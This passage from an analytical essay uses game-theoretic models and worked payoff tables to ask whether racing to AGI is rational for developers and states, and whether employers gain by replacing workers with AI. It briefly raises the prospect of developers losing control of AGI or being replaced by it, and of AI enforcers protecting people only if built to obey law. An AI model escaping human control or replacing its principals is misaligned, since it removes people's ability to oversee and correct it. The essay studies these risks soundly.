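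Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence without working, but they live in a society that still needs most of its members, and many have children who work and vote. Owners without jobs would also depend on the law to protect their property more than workers do, because they could not earn back what they lost if nobody needed their labour. Votes may lose some of their influence as well. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

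Mohseni replies to Hanson that laws need someone to enforce them. If AI systems enforce them, people's property is safe only if those systems care about people or are built with a constraint that makes them obey the law. Developers might manage to build such a constraint, and votes and property could then protect people who had no other leverage. Mohseni thinks people should secure commitments of this kind while they can still stop the transition, because a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

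Judges and police officers have a personal reason to protect pensioners' rights because they expect to draw pensions themselves, but an AI system that replaced them would need a different reason.

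## Whether racing is rational for developers and states

Developers and states could be racing to build AGI without having a good reason to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where every prize goes to whoever wins at checkers, so their effort is wasted. Her main comparison is with cities that each rush to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are bringing in horses is not a good enough reason for a city to want the biggest one.

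The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else, and to argue for giving up on agreements because rivals will never stop. Both arguments depend on racing being in the racers' interests. If rivals wrongly believe that it is, somebody might persuade them to stop.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on getting it before China does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but set out its assumptions fairly:

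1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it, while competitors do not, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

American officials have adopted much of this. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. A state can think this way without wanting domination. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states look after their own strength because no higher authority will protect them, and that automated labour could become the source of economic power. Replacing people is therefore a large part of what a state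 stands to gain from AGI. It could expand its workforce as fast as it could build data centres, and use some of the AI workers to design weapons.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that a treaty would fail, because a country that took AI seriously enough to fear an accident would also realise that being a few months behind could mean being behind for good, and would be tempted to break out of any agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hunter Ash's argument that nuclear deterrence is no guide. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but those who fear AGI think that building it is the same as "firing" it. A country that had held back from building AGI would therefore have nothing to retaliate with.

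### Two equal rivals

The argument can be tested with invented numbers. Two equally matched rivals, either companies or states, are each deciding whether to race. Winning is worth W, losing is worth L, and a disaster leaves both with 0. The chance of disaster is 2% if neither races, 15% if only one does and 30% if both do. If there is no disaster, a rival that races alone wins, and each has an even chance of winning if both race or neither does.

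Let W be 10 and L be 4. If neither rival races, each can expect 98% of 7 (the average of W and L), which is 6.86. The table shows one rival's expected result in each case.

| W = 10, L = 4 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6.86 | 3.4 |
| Race | 8.5 | 4.9 |

Racing is better in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy. Both rivals race and get 4.9 each, although they would each get 6.86 if neither raced. They are in the same position as the two bakeries, except that they also risk ruin.

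Now suppose that winning is worth only 5, perhaps because the winner loses control of its AGI or ends up replaced by it.

| W = 5, L = 4 | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4.41 | 3.4 |
| Race | 4.25 | 3.15 |

Holding back is now the dominant strategy, so the rivals don't need a treaty, even though none of the risks has changed. With these risks, racing is dominant only if W, the value of winning, is more than about 5.7. Two people who agree about every danger can therefore still disagree about racing if they disagree about how much winning is worth.

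If losing is also as bad as disaster, so that L is 0, racing becomes dominant again even with W at 5. Racing while the other side holds back would bring 4.25, compared with 2.45 for mutual restraint, and racing against a racer would bring 1.75, compared with 0 for holding back. Aschenbrenner's case for racing can therefore rest on the fear of living under whoever wins, even if the prize for winning isn't very large.

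Higher risks change the game. If W is again 10 and L is 4, but the chance of disaster rises to 35% with one racer and 50% with two, racing alone brings 6.5, slightly less than the 6.86 from mutual restraint. Against a rival who races, racing brings 3.5 and holding back only 2.6. Each side therefore does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase a hare alone if they doubt each other. With these figures, each rival should hold back if it is more than about 71% sure that the other will.

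### How likely disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for the chance of disaster at which the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If winning is worth W and disaster is worth −D, relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, that chance is W/(W + D). When disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly Ash's threshold. It falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

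The post calls nine a conservative figure because disaster probably means extinction. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible. A commenter on the post makes the good objection that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly. The formula also ignores how bad it is to lose. This is correct for finding where the game changes, because nobody loses to a rival who holds back. But if losing would be terrible, each side needs much more confidence that the other will hold back before it dares to stop.

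Real rivals are rarely equal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a front-runner and a laggard who can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find four possible situations:

- If both sides think catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause, whatever the other does.
- If both fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
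- In between, each prefers to pause if the other does, as in the stag hunt.
- A front-runner may pause because it has a lot to lose, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last case doesn't appear in models with equal players, and it gives a reason to doubt that the leading country can stop the race by setting an example. Pausing is rational more often when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

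Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is a co-author. But the paper claims only that a moratorium *can* be in a state's interest, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for one is limited at present. Their 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, though typical forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5%.

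### When one side's restraint makes nobody safer

In the example of two equal rivals, the second racer raises the risk of disaster from 15% to 30%, so holding back lowers the risk even if the other side races. Several models leave out this benefit, which makes their conclusions much more pessimistic.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 4, and that a country has a 50% chance of coming first if both go at the same pace and an 80% chance if it alone accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff by 30% of the difference between the prizes, or 1.8. If the expected harm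 to each country from accelerated development is less than 1.8, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they face a coordination game in which both could hold back.

Even then, mutual acceleration is stable, because the harm falls on both countries as soon as either one accelerates. A country whose rival has already accelerated can't reduce the harm by going slowly and would only lower its own chance of winning.

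Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, makes the same point using investment theory. Uncertainty is normally a reason to wait, since a company unsure of the oil price can keep its drilling rights and decide later. Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1 and that it has an 80% chance of being safe. Safe AGI is worth 3 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and everyone loses 20 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −2.6, but letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 20, or −4. If everyone loses 40 in a disaster instead, the figures become −6.6 and −8, and the gap is still 1.4. The size of the disaster cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever deploys first, and rational players go ahead with a project that they expect to make them worse off. Tan calls the conditions under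 which this happens the "suicide region".

The result gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If you believe your own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and your rival's only 70%, waiting is worth −6, and you would rather deploy a worthless AGI (−5) than let your rival deploy theirs. Fear of disaster then becomes a reason to hurry. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman as people who justify their speed this way. Two rivals can each believe that their own AGI is the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

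All this assumes that the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same time whatever you did. But in Tan's own model, AGI becomes safer the longer its developer works on safety. A rival under less pressure could spend longer on that work, in which case your restraint would reduce the risk. Whether it would do so depends on the rival and can't be determined from the mathematics.

Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming that states care about relative strength. They measure a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down for safety loses ground, so both cut safety to the minimum. This explains why states might race but not why they would regret it. With a multiplier of 0.5, each state scores 5 if both have a capability of 10, but only 4 if both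 slow down to 8. On this measure of security alone, both states prefer mutual restraint only if the multiplier is above 1, meaning they care more about the rival's strength than about their own.

### The number of competitors

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the model that most later ones build on. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, and the team with the most left wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 can give up almost 0.3 for safety and still beat a team with 0.6 that gives up nothing. If the other team improves to 0.8, the leader must give up less than 0.1 to be sure of winning. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and, perhaps surprisingly, with how much they know about each other's progress.

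The number of teams in the race depends partly on the prize. Every team pays for its research, even if it loses, so a team with a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 10 expects to get back 2 and won't enter if entry costs 3. If losers could sell what they had built for 2, the same team would expect 3.6 and would enter. Valuable products along the way can therefore draw many teams into the race even when most of them expect to lose.

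*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

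Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the same threshold determines whether it also makes the race safer. With few firms, it can reduce the danger because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, while above the threshold it increases the danger. A government that restricts compute could therefore make a small group of developers less careful.

Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown limit. Going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. The two models disagree partly because the later one holds the industry's total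 resources fixed and lets firms choose between speed and safety. Policymakers would need to know where a new competitor's resources come from before relying on either result. If the earlier model is closer to the truth, though, merging four careful developers into two would do little to reduce the danger from a reckless fifth.

### Races in the laboratory

These models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had about 340 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose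 with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups with a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, although they had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

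The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were ahead after a round in which both played Safe were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed. And because only the winner can suffer the setback, the rules give a trailing player a reason to play Unsafe. Someone who expects to lose may choose it for the extra points rather than out of fear.

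Some recklessness was rational for the others too. In a nine-round race (the average length) with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright but has a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected score of about 99. A player who chooses Unsafe every time can expect about 12. The game therefore tests how people behave when a little corner-cutting raises their expected score. It is less informative about the race to AGI, where a disaster would also harm the losers and bystanders.

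In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but people varied far more than any one model did. These results don't show that Claude is cautious or Gemini reckless. Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the consequences of each choice raised its Unsafe rate from 52% to 61%. The seven models may understand the game much better, but a low rate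 of Unsafe choices doesn't show that a model weighed the risks.

### What the winner would get

The value of W depends largely on whether being first brings a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. Turning a technical lead into military power also requires factories and large numbers of weapons, which may take a long time to build.

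A lead may also be hard to keep. Followers can learn from the leader's products, and spies can steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, while keeping out a determined state takes level 5. A rival that expected to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The best reply is that AI may start to improve itself. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. A modest lead could then become decisive before the rival had time to steal or destroy anything.

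But this reply also weakens the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people must stay in control of the AI to gain any advantage from it, and that they are most likely to lose control when development is fastest. The rapid progress that would make W very large would therefore also make disaster more likely. Progress slow enough for people to supervise gives rivals more time to catch up, so a supporter of racing needs progress that is fast enough to leave rivals behind but still slow enough to control. That is possible, but the case is narrower than Aschenbrenner's confident language suggests.

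Even after a successful start, the winning country could gradually lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, since its government would have the same reasons to hand work and decisions to machines. For a company, W is more doubtful still. A firm that built something capable of dominating the world would probably not keep it for long, because its own government would have strong reasons to take it over.

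### What racing adds to the danger

Many supporters of racing accept that AGI is dangerous, but they expect technical research to make it do what its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that success in this research would remove only one of at least five dangers. People could still use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of rapid disruptions could bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand over control. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%, and solving the technical problem completely would reduce it only to 19%.

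They pay particular attention to nuclear war. AI could help a country find its enemy's submarines and missiles, which would make a surprise attack more tempting and push the enemy towards firing early. Autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly, and leaders who relied on AI might have only minutes to decide. Much of this could happen without a race to AGI, but the race makes the countries more hostile to each other and gives them less time to work out safeguards.

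Their argument about research also centres on time. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails one. Faster computers also don't shorten the time it takes to pass laws or negotiate treaties.

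Supporters of racing have two answers. The first is that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, and that those systems may soon do much of the research themselves, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned. The second is that a developer with a year's lead could use some of that time for safety work. This is a good reason to prefer a large lead to a small one, but a developer who believes that a lead is decisive will be reluctant to give up any of it, and in a close race no developer has time to spare.

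Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by adjusting the payoffs step by step. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the extra dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

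They say that racing is no longer dominant in the third row. That is strictly correct, but racing there is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the last step gives anyone a positive reason to stop, because cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on cooperation being available.

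They could have made the third row more favourable to their argument. If a winner can't dominate the world, losing to it is less terrible, so the payoff of 0 for holding back alone should be higher. If it rose above 1, a state would do better to hold back even when its rival races. They come close to this point in a footnote, where they accept that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory.

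### Whether the rival would race anyway

In every row of that table, racing is the better response to a rival who races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to do so. A state that races also makes its rivals more likely to race, so states can start a race by believing they are already in one.

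In 2025 they argued that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was pursuing a race to AGI. This is now the weakest part of their argument, because later in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and describes both as barely controlled.

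Still, some participants might be willing to leave the race even though it has begun. Chinese companies may be racing because American ones are. If so, Aschenbrenner's fourth assumption is true partly because people in Washington acted on it.

A state could also try to stop its rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time. But better algorithms would gradually reduce the need for large, visible data centres, and if projects became hard to hack, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly suspected a secret project might then start a war over it.

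RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for caution. In its simplest model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, the possibility of a first strike, or repeated rounds of play makes the situation less stable. Rational rivals may therefore end up sabotaging each other whether or not it makes either of them safer.

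### Whether rivals could agree to slow down

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties large enough to make cheating a worse choice than complying, whereas in a stag hunt each side needs only to be sure that the other is complying. In both cases, each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

Verification is more practical for AI than for many kinds of software because training the most advanced systems still takes large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor, though this may change as algorithms improve. Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets, so researchers are looking for methods that show compliance and reveal little else. Revealing how close each competitor is to success could also make the race less safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take greater risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. Tan similarly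 expects verification to calm the race while everyone is far from AGI, but to cause a sprint at the end if a competitor that is behind learns that its rival is about to succeed.

The repeated version of the RAND model also suggests that an early agreement would be easier to keep. In this version, by Abraham and colleagues, two countries receive benefits in each round before AGI arrives, and if one accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, the countries have a long period of ordinary benefits to protect, and cooperation can last if mutual restraint leaves them better off in each round than mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, they have less of this period left to protect, and the final prize counts for more. Governments that wait for proof that AGI is near before negotiating may therefore find it harder to agree.

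Changing the payoffs might do more than a promise to pause. If rivals agreed in advance to share the benefits of AGI equally, neither would gain by building it first. Tan also suggests making the winner liable for the harm it causes. His formula for the necessary liability falls to zero when the winner takes everything, which can't be right. In the numerical example above, the winner would have to be liable for the full 20 to have a reason to wait until deployment was worthwhile. No company could pay for a global catastrophe afterward, so it would have to put up the money beforehand.

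In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues take such figures as a sign that an agreement is becoming more likely. But American polls are weak evidence of what the US government would sign and no evidence of what the Chinese government would sign, although Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement in June 2026.

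Developers have asked for outside restraint while they keep racing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A sensible player in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for restraint while competing, even though doing both looks hypocritical. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a rule for the whole industry can benefit the firms it binds, because none of them has to sacrifice safety to keep up. However, the 2023 statement, like the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, required nothing of its signatories, so support for a specific law that would burden their companies would be better evidence of sincerity.

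An agreement between the companies could violate competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government could avoid that problem by imposing the same limit on every company.

A developer can still slow down by itself. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a firm convincingly commits to more caution, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a company can usually abandon a slower pace soon after announcing it.

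## Whether it is rational for employers to replace workers when rivals do

An employer who replaces staff with AI saves their wages, but businesses also need those workers as customers. If every employer does the same, they could all have lower costs but too few people to sell to. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this in *The AI Layoff Trap* and conclude that rational employers will automate more than is good for their own profits, even if they see the problem coming. Whether this would happen in a real economy depends mostly on where the saved wages go.

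### How the trap works

Suppose seven firms share a market equally. A task costs $1 in wages if a person does it and 30 cents if AI does it, so automating it saves 70 cents (s in the model). A worker who loses the task recovers 30% of the lost dollar through other work or benefits, and so is 70 cents poorer. Workers spend half their income on the seven firms' products, so the firms together lose 35 cents of sales (ℓ). The firm that automated the task bears only a seventh of this loss, or 5 cents, and its rivals bear the other 30 cents.

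Fitting AI into a firm's work also costs something, and firms start with the easiest tasks. In the model, the cost of automating the next task is kα, where α is the share of tasks already automated. With k at $1, the first task costs almost nothing to automate and the last costs $1. A firm keeps going until this cost equals what it gains from one more task:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.70 − 0.05)/1 = 65%

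N is the number of firms. If the seven firms had a single owner, that owner would count the whole 35 cents of lost sales and stop much earlier:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.70 − 0.35)/1 = 35%

The two rates differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 30 percentage points. Workers' income falls to 54.5% of its starting level, compared with 75.5% at the lower rate.

Owners lose much less. In Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, customers other than the workers spend $10 for every $7 of the original wage bill. Each firm's profit is then still slightly higher than before anyone automated, but about 5% lower than it would be at 35% automation, so employers miss out on most of the possible gain.

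More competition widens the gap. Two firms would automate 52.5% of tasks and a hundred firms almost 70%. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the most excessive automation in industries with many small competitors rather than among dominant technology companies. The gap also widens if AI gets more done per task than a person, because each firm then hopes to take sales from its rivals, though these gains cancel out when all of them automate.

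The writer John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, connects this to Karl Marx's argument that competition forces firms to do things that make sense for each of them but damage the economy they all depend on.

### Whether employers could promise to hold back

Suppose the seven firms agree to automate only 35% of tasks. A firm that secretly automates 65% gains 4.5 cents for each dollar of its original wage bill, and its six rivals lose 1.5 cents each. Automating 65% is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the most profitable choice whatever the other firms do, because their choices affect how much the firm sells but not what it gains by automating another task.

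In the simplest version of the model, automation has no set-up costs and firms automate either everything or nothing. Firms face a prisoner's dilemma if AI saves less than the sales it destroys. Suppose a worker costs $1 a task and AI costs 80 cents. Automating a task saves a firm 20 cents and costs it 5 cents of its own sales, so every firm automates everything, and each ends up saving 20 cents a task but losing 35. If AI costs 30 cents, each firm saves 70 cents and loses 35, so full automation benefits the owners as a group and only the workers lose. Employers are therefore most likely to harm themselves with AI that is only slightly cheaper than people, and their self-interest becomes a weaker argument against full automation as AI gets cheaper.

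Firms that compete for years may also cooperate even when cheating is the dominant strategy in a single round. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, November 2026 version) examines arrangements in which everyone stops cooperating once somebody cheats. If each year were a new round of the seven-firm game, a firm that cheated would gain 4.5 cents a year until its rivals noticed, then lose 4.5 cents a year after they all went back to 65%. A firm that discounts future profits by 10% a year would keep its promise if it expected its rivals to notice within about seven years. That seems achievable for seven firms that know each other well.

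Falk and Tsoukalas give some good reasons to doubt that firms could keep an agreement to limit automation. Firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and automation is expensive to undo. With hundreds of firms, one cheat would be hard to notice and harder to punish. An agreement among only some firms would help less. If four of the seven firms acted together, they would automate 50% of their tasks while the other three stayed at 65%. New firms that hadn't joined the agreement could also enter the market, and competition law might forbid the agreement, as it might forbid one between AI developers.

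### When keeping staff is the better business

Falk and Tsoukalas assume at first that AI and people do a task equally well. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) consider firms such as law practices and design studios, where specialists working with AI provide a better service than AI alone. All the firms already use AI and must decide whether to keep their specialists. The specialists' salaries are the same in good and bad years, while a firm pays for AI only as it uses it, so the specialists are worth keeping only if there are enough customers.

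For example, a firm with a team might keep 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and spend $20,000 a month on salaries. A firm without a team has no salaries to pay but keeps only 60 cents, because it charges less and needs more AI. The team pays for itself if monthly sales are above $100,000. If staff spend half their pay at other local firms, sales might be $105,000 when the other firms keep their teams and $95,000 when they don't. The table shows monthly profit in thousands of dollars.

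| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the team | 64 | 56 |
| Automate | 63 | 57 |

Employers deciding whether to replace workers face a stag hunt. Every firm earns the most if all of them keep their teams, and they could keep a promise to do so if they believed each other. But once they have all automated, a firm that rebuilds its team alone loses money.

Local ownership doesn't necessarily help. Automated firms send more of each dollar to an AI company elsewhere, so less stays in the area to replace the lost wages. Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership can even widen the range of conditions in which firms might get stuck.

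An employer's best choice therefore depends on whether workers still add something that customers will pay for. With current AI, they plausibly do at many firms. That would change if AI alone could match people working with AI, as critics of the race expect AGI to do. Every firm would then prefer to automate, regardless of what its rivals did.

### Where the saved wages go

In the basic layoff-trap model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Relaxing this assumption narrows the gap, but closes it completely only if owners spend all their profits there. If the owners of the seven firms spent half their profits in the sector, the firms would still automate 61% of tasks. If the owners spent 90%, the firms would still automate 48%.

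The model also covers only one sector. Falk and Tsoukalas think this understates the danger, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. But the saved wages don't disappear. In a commentary carried by Finviz, MacDonell appeals to Say's law, the principle that production creates income which somebody is likely to spend. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, says AI may currently be supporting demand because rising share prices encourage shareholders to spend more and companies are investing heavily in buildings and equipment. None of this guarantees that spending will keep up, because people can save money without anyone investing it.

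Some of the money also reaches customers through lower prices. Firms in the model sell everything they produce for whatever buyers will pay, so prices fall when spending falls. With the same outside customers as before, prices are about 6% lower at 65% automation than at 35%. Falk and Tsoukalas count the firms' lost revenue but not what buyers save, though they acknowledge a similar omission for the case where AI is more productive than people. Lower prices don't make up for the workers' loss, since their income is 28% lower. But because buyers keep some of the lost revenue, treating all of it as waste is misleading.

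The most important assumption is that displaced workers recover only part of their income. If they recovered all of it, the gap would vanish. If they moved to jobs that paid 20% more, each automated task would add 10 cents to the firms' sales. Competition would then lead the seven firms to automate too little, 71% of their tasks when 80% would be best for them, because most of the extra sales would go to rivals.

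Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because people who lose their jobs have usually suffered large, lasting losses of income. That is good evidence about displaced workers, but firms' sales depend on everyone's pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, total pay rises until machines can do about four fifths of all tasks, then collapses. If that is right, employers who automate help each other at first and harm each other only much later. Employment records show little displacement so far, but they don't show whether such a turning point will come.

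Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation can lower or raise long-run consumption in a model where prices adjust freely. Consumption falls if automation mainly replaces low-skilled work, makes it harder to move into skilled work, makes existing equipment obsolete and enriches only a few owners. It rises if productivity grows faster, less equipment becomes obsolete and more people share in the profits. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes. But he chose several of the important numbers to create contrasting scenarios, so the model gives reason to be uncertain about the outcome and does little to predict it.

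### A slump that a central bank could turn into a boom

If the problem is too little spending, a central bank can cut interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, consider an economy where workers spend all they earn and wealthy owners save much of their income. Automation lets the economy produce more but moves income from workers to owners. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, spending falls. Firms expect weak sales and don't invest more, so output falls even though technology has improved.

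In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the amount the economy could produce by 10%. The table gives the long-run results from their formulas.

| | Before | Real interest rate unchanged | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 40 | 47 |

The same technology leaves workers either 12% poorer or 5% richer, depending on what the central bank does. In a slump, owners as a group earn no less than they did before, but they miss the higher earnings a boom would have brought. Some of the firms that automated can end up with lower sales.

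When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices, and the central bank has to accept some inflation or some unemployment. However, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), Kevin Warsh, then Donald Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, argued that productivity gains from AI would let the Fed cut rates without causing inflation. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, inflation rises at first and eventually falls slightly below target.

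The second limit comes later, because building the new machines keeps spending high for a while. Once they are built, workers' smaller share of income holds spending down. Full employment may then require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily set. MacDonell thinks the American economy is far from this point. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump either, and say only that whether one happens may depend on policy.

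If a central bank did keep total spending up, one employer's layoffs would no longer reduce the sales of employers in general. Applying the layoff trap to a whole country therefore assumes that economic policy fails to maintain spending. The trap is more plausible for a single industry or city. The region in Banerjee and Wang's model shares its interest rate with the rest of the country, so the central bank can't cut rates just to help that region's law firms.

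Central banks would find the effects of AGI much harder to offset than those of a three-point change in capital's share. By the same formula, a rise in that share from 40% to 80% would halve output if the real interest rate stayed the same. Central banks have no experience of offsetting a change that large.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Employers may automate too quickly even if there is plenty of demand. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that workers need time to change occupations. A worker replaced by a machine may earn little for a few years, retrain and then see their pay recover. They would like to borrow against their later pay, but banks seldom lend to people without work.

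A firm that invests in automation compares its costs and returns using the market interest rate. To a displaced worker who can't borrow, a dollar this year is worth far more than that rate implies. Slowing automation raises these workers' pay in the years when they need it most. In the basic version of the model, taxing automation and helping people change jobs together make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

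The more realistic version, which Beraja and Zorzi fit to American data, has some losers. The best tax starts at about 5%, reaches 7% after ten years and is close to zero by year 25. It extends the time that automation takes to get halfway from 16 years to 22. The gains and losses are equivalent to these permanent changes in consumption:

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
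| Other workers | −0.19% |
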